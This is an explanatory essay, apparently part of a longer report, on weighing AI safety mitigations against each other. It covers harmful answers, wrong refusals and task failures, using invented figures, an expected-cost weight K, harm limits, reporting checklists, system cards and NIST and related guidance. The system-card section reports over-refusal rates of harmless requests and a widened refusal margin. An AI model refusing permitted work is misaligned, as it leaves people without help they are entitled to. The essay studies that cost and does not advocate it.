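The filter has the highest average and may well be the right choice, but the average depends on an unstated judgment about how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, 20,000 acceptable look-alikes and 979,000 ordinary tasks. One percentage point is then 10 harmful answers, 200 wrong refusals or 9,790 failed tasks. Equal weights therefore count one harmful answer as equivalent to 20 wrong refusals or 979 failed tasks, ratios that few developers would choose deliberately.

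The developer can weight harm more heavily. Fine-tuning ranks above the filter once harm has more than 3.8 times the weight of each of the other axes. She should choose the weights before seeing the results, or at least show how the ranking changes with them.

Some compromises never have the best weighted average, whatever the weights. Suppose the only options are the baseline, the fine-tuned model and a third version with 60 harmful answers and 70 wrong refusals per 1,000. The third version achieves 67% of fine-tuning's reduction in harm with 71% of its extra refusals, so one of the other two always has a better weighted average of these two rates. But if the limits were 7% for harmful answers and 8% for wrong refusals, the third version would be the only one the developer could use.

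A summary is easier to check when readers can see how it combines the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) tried this in its ARIA 0.1 pilot evaluation, combining evidence from model testing, red teaming and field testing in "measurement trees", which it describes as transparent and customisable.

### Counting the cost in use

The expected-cost rule takes into account how often each failure would happen and how bad it would be. Let K be the number of wrong refusals that are together as bad as one harmful answer. Leaving ordinary tasks aside for the moment,

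cost = K × harmful answers + wrong refusals

In the million requests above, the baseline would give 120 harmful answers and 400 wrong refusals. The filter would leave 50 and 600, and fine-tuning 30 and 1,800. Fine-tuning therefore prevents 20 more harmful answers than the filter and causes 1,200 more wrong refusals, or 60 for each harmful answer prevented. It is the better choice only if K is more than 60:

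| K | Cost of baseline | Cost of filter | Cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 650 | 1,830 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 2,100 | 2,700 |
| 60 | 7,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 100 | 12,400 | 5,600 | 4,800 |

Comparing fine-tuning only with the baseline would be misleading. Fine-tuning prevents 90 harmful answers but adds 1,400 refusals, or about 16 for each harmful answer prevented, which seems well worth it if K is 30. But the filter prevents 70 of those 90 with fewer than 3 added refusals each, so using fine-tuning instead prevents only 20 more harmful answers, with 60 added refusals for each.

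K depends on the harm. A developer might set it at 5 for a crude joke and in the thousands for advice on poisoning somebody. She could then look for a mitigation that is strict about poisons and lenient about jokes.

The choice also depends on who uses the product. Fine-tuning refuses 6 percentage points more of the look-alikes than the filter and gives harmful answers to 2 points fewer of the harmful requests, so

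break-even K = (0.06 × look-alikes) / (0.02 × harmful requests) = 3 × look-alikes per harmful request

Here are three invented products, assuming that the test results hold for each of them:

| Product | Harmful requests per million | Look-alikes per million | Break-even K |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 1,000 | 20,000 | 60 |
| Pharmacy chatbot | 500 | 100,000 | 600 |
| Anonymous service that attracts misuse | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3 |

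The pharmacy should probably use the filter and the anonymous service fine-tuning, although both are relying on the same test.

Ordinary tasks could matter more than either of the other axes. The fine-tuned model passed 1.6 percentage points fewer of them than the model with the filter. If that difference is real, fine-tuning would cause about 15,700 more failed tasks per million requests. If each failure is also as bad as a wrong refusal, the general chatbot's break-even K would rise from 60 to about 840. However, 500 tasks were too few to show whether fine-tuning had lowered the pass rate, so the developer should test more ordinary tasks before she spends more money on harmful prompts.

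The figure of 60 is rough. If she treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, the difference in harm could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the break-even K could be from about 30 to 400. The two mitigations may also differ less when determined users reword refused requests than they did on single requests.

Expected cost is least reliable for rare disasters. Princeton University researchers point out that ordinary accuracy scores count a result in the wrong format and a deleted production database as equal failures. Using a single K has the same flaw if harmful answers vary greatly in severity. The researchers recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average, since rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than frequent harmless ones.

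These rules work better together. The developer can first drop options that are clearly worse on every axis, then apply a strict limit to the gravest harms, and finally compare the remaining options over a range of values of K. If the same mitigation is best at every plausible value, she doesn't need to choose a value.

### Who decides when a model is safe enough

Experiments cannot determine the harm limit, the weights or K. Weidinger and colleagues discuss this problem by asking when a model is "fair enough". They argue that measurements are of little use without a threshold for acceptable performance, and that setting one accountably requires organising input from many kinds of people.

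Because people disagree about what is acceptable, someone also has to decide whose opinion counts for a particular product. For the newspaper's summaries, it could be the readers, the journalists or the people in the articles. Limits may also need revision, because a permanent limit could preserve the values of the time it was written. Weidinger and colleagues add that riskier uses call for stricter limits, and that for some very high-stakes uses it may be impossible to give the necessary assurance for a language model. In those cases, the developer should use something other than a language model.

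One argument for a single public standard is that a developer who sets her own limit can choose one her model already meets. Another is that the harm may fall on other people. A company loses customers when its chatbot refuses ordinary questions, but it may lose nothing when the chatbot helps a fraudster rob a stranger. A company that chooses K itself therefore has a reason to set it too low.

Some protections also apply whatever the product. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations ask NIST to treat discriminatory outputs as worst-case behaviour, and they want assessment to be mandatory for any system used in an area that civil rights law covers. After testing whether language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses, the Alliance concluded that the highest-stakes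 decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure.

The argument for setting limits by application is that errors have different consequences in different applications, as they do for the pharmacy and the anonymous service. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives the example of two employers using a hiring tool, one of whom may want it to find every strong candidate and the other to screen out every weak one. The Princeton researchers observe that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but not when it acts alone. NIST has also moved in this direction with a draft framework that, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

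The case for a public standard is strongest where the harm falls on people who had no say in choosing the product, such as a fraudster's victim. The organisation running the product usually knows more about what its users need and has a reason to avoid wrong refusals. It therefore makes sense to set a public minimum standard for harm to outsiders, and to let organisations set stricter limits for each application and decide how many wrong refusals to tolerate. NFHA proposes something similar, with enhanced standards for high-stakes uses such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. It also asks NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm, which matters because a limit has little effect if nothing happens when a system exceeds it.

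### What to report

Readers may have a different K or a different mix of requests, so they need the figures behind the choice. For the invented example, a report would contain the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model version, system prompt, temperature, filter threshold and test date |
| Arms | Results for the baseline, both mitigations and every other setting the developer tried |
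| Prompts | Sources and languages of all 2,500 prompts, and whether the developer had seen them before |
| Scorer errors | Sensitivity and specificity on each version, with the number of human labels |
| Every axis | All scores with intervals, such as 3.0% harmful answers (2.1% to 4.3%) after fine-tuning |
| Subgroup results | The same scores by language, dialect, group of users and category of harm |
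| Failed tests | Fine-tuning's failure to meet the 3-point quality margin, and any runs that crashed |
| Untested harms | For example, harm in long conversations or when the model acts as an agent |
| Decision | The rule, the limit or value of K, who chose it and when |

Much of this list matches *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, Canada's department for innovation and industry. ISED also asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test and any relationship with the developer. It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation.

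If a judge model scored the outputs, ISED wants the report to include the judge's version and prompt. NFHA found in its housing test that this may not be enough, because the provider can withdraw the judge model. Evaluators should therefore keep the original outputs so that another judge can rescore them. Reading the raw data also helped NFHA find invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

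Evaluators shouldn't publish everything, though, because working attack prompts would help attackers and public test questions may end up in later models' training data. ISED suggests describing how a sensitive dataset was built and checked, sharing the details only with trusted bodies, and withholding a large part of any test set. Withholding material makes a result harder for outsiders to check, so evaluators should withhold only what is risky and always publish the scores.

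### What recent system cards include

A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, covers both sides of the trade-off, including several results that got worse. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave harmless responses to single messages slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and did worse on surveillance and influence operations.

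The comparison with Opus 5 helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any mitigation. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent come closer to providing a baseline, because they left out the additional safeguards used in its products. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. An evaluator would need to run the same tasks with the safeguards on to measure how they affect both refusals of malicious requests and help with the other tasks.

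The card also describes a trade-off between harm and over-refusal. Because of the model's abilities in cybersecurity, Anthropic temporarily adopted a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its safeguards while it works to reduce its classifiers' false alarms. This is reasonable if a successful attack would be very harmful. But to judge whether the margin is the right size, readers need to know how many legitimate requests it blocks and how many attacks it stops.

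Exact figures let readers judge whether a model refuses too many harmless requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a LessWrong commentary, reports that Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests but refused 0.23% of harmless ones, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. In a million such harmless requests, that is 2,300 wrong refusals instead of 500, yet the increase would lower an average of the harmful-request and harmless-request scores by less than a tenth of a point. The commentary considers the rate acceptable because the refusals were confined to potentially sensitive topics.

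A change of policy can also make rates from different cards hard to compare. With Opus 5, Anthropic began to allow users at all access levels to look for vulnerabilities in source code, while still blocking the same work on compiled programs. The same refusal could therefore be correct under the old policy and wrong under the new one. The evaluator should score both versions of the model under one policy and say which policy she used.

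Evidence about mitigations can also appear outside system cards. Anthropic, for example, expects to publish a separate risk report every three to six months. It says that its system cards analyse some dimensions of risk, while the risk report also covers security controls and deployment safeguards. A reader may need both documents to compare a safeguard's benefits with its side effects. Results for particular groups of users deserve a separate check, since developers' reporting on bias had declined in the releases that Reuel and colleagues examined.

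### What official guidance asks for

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The international network's July 2026 guide still links to the draft.

The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results, and much of its advice suits a comparison of mitigations. In their comment on the draft, Princeton researchers quote its recommendation to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and support its suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. In their work on a customer service benchmark, they found from transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which accuracy scores alone could not have revealed.

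But the draft mainly concerns what models can do, although NIST says that many of the practices it describes also apply to other properties, such as robustness. NIST's work on statistics also mainly concerns ability. AI 800-3 presents a method that often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and illustrates it with 22 models on three benchmarks that test ability.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, also concentrates on capabilities. Its guide advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample, and to use the same scoring criteria for every model. It warns that evaluators who automate may be tempted to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they care about. The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, tests of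 how models tend to behave, studies of human uplift or the interpretation of results. Anyone evaluating a mitigation needs to interpret results, and usually needs to do at least one of the other three.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for developers. According to the network's guide, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In the invented example, internal validity would mean that fine-tuning, not a change of system prompt, caused the fall in harmful answers. External validity would mean that the fall also happens with real users, and reproducibility would mean that another team could repeat the result. A developer could demonstrate all three for the fine-tuned model's 3% harm rate and still not know whether to choose that model over the filter. To decide,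 the developer also needs the refusal rates, the mix of requests and a value for K.
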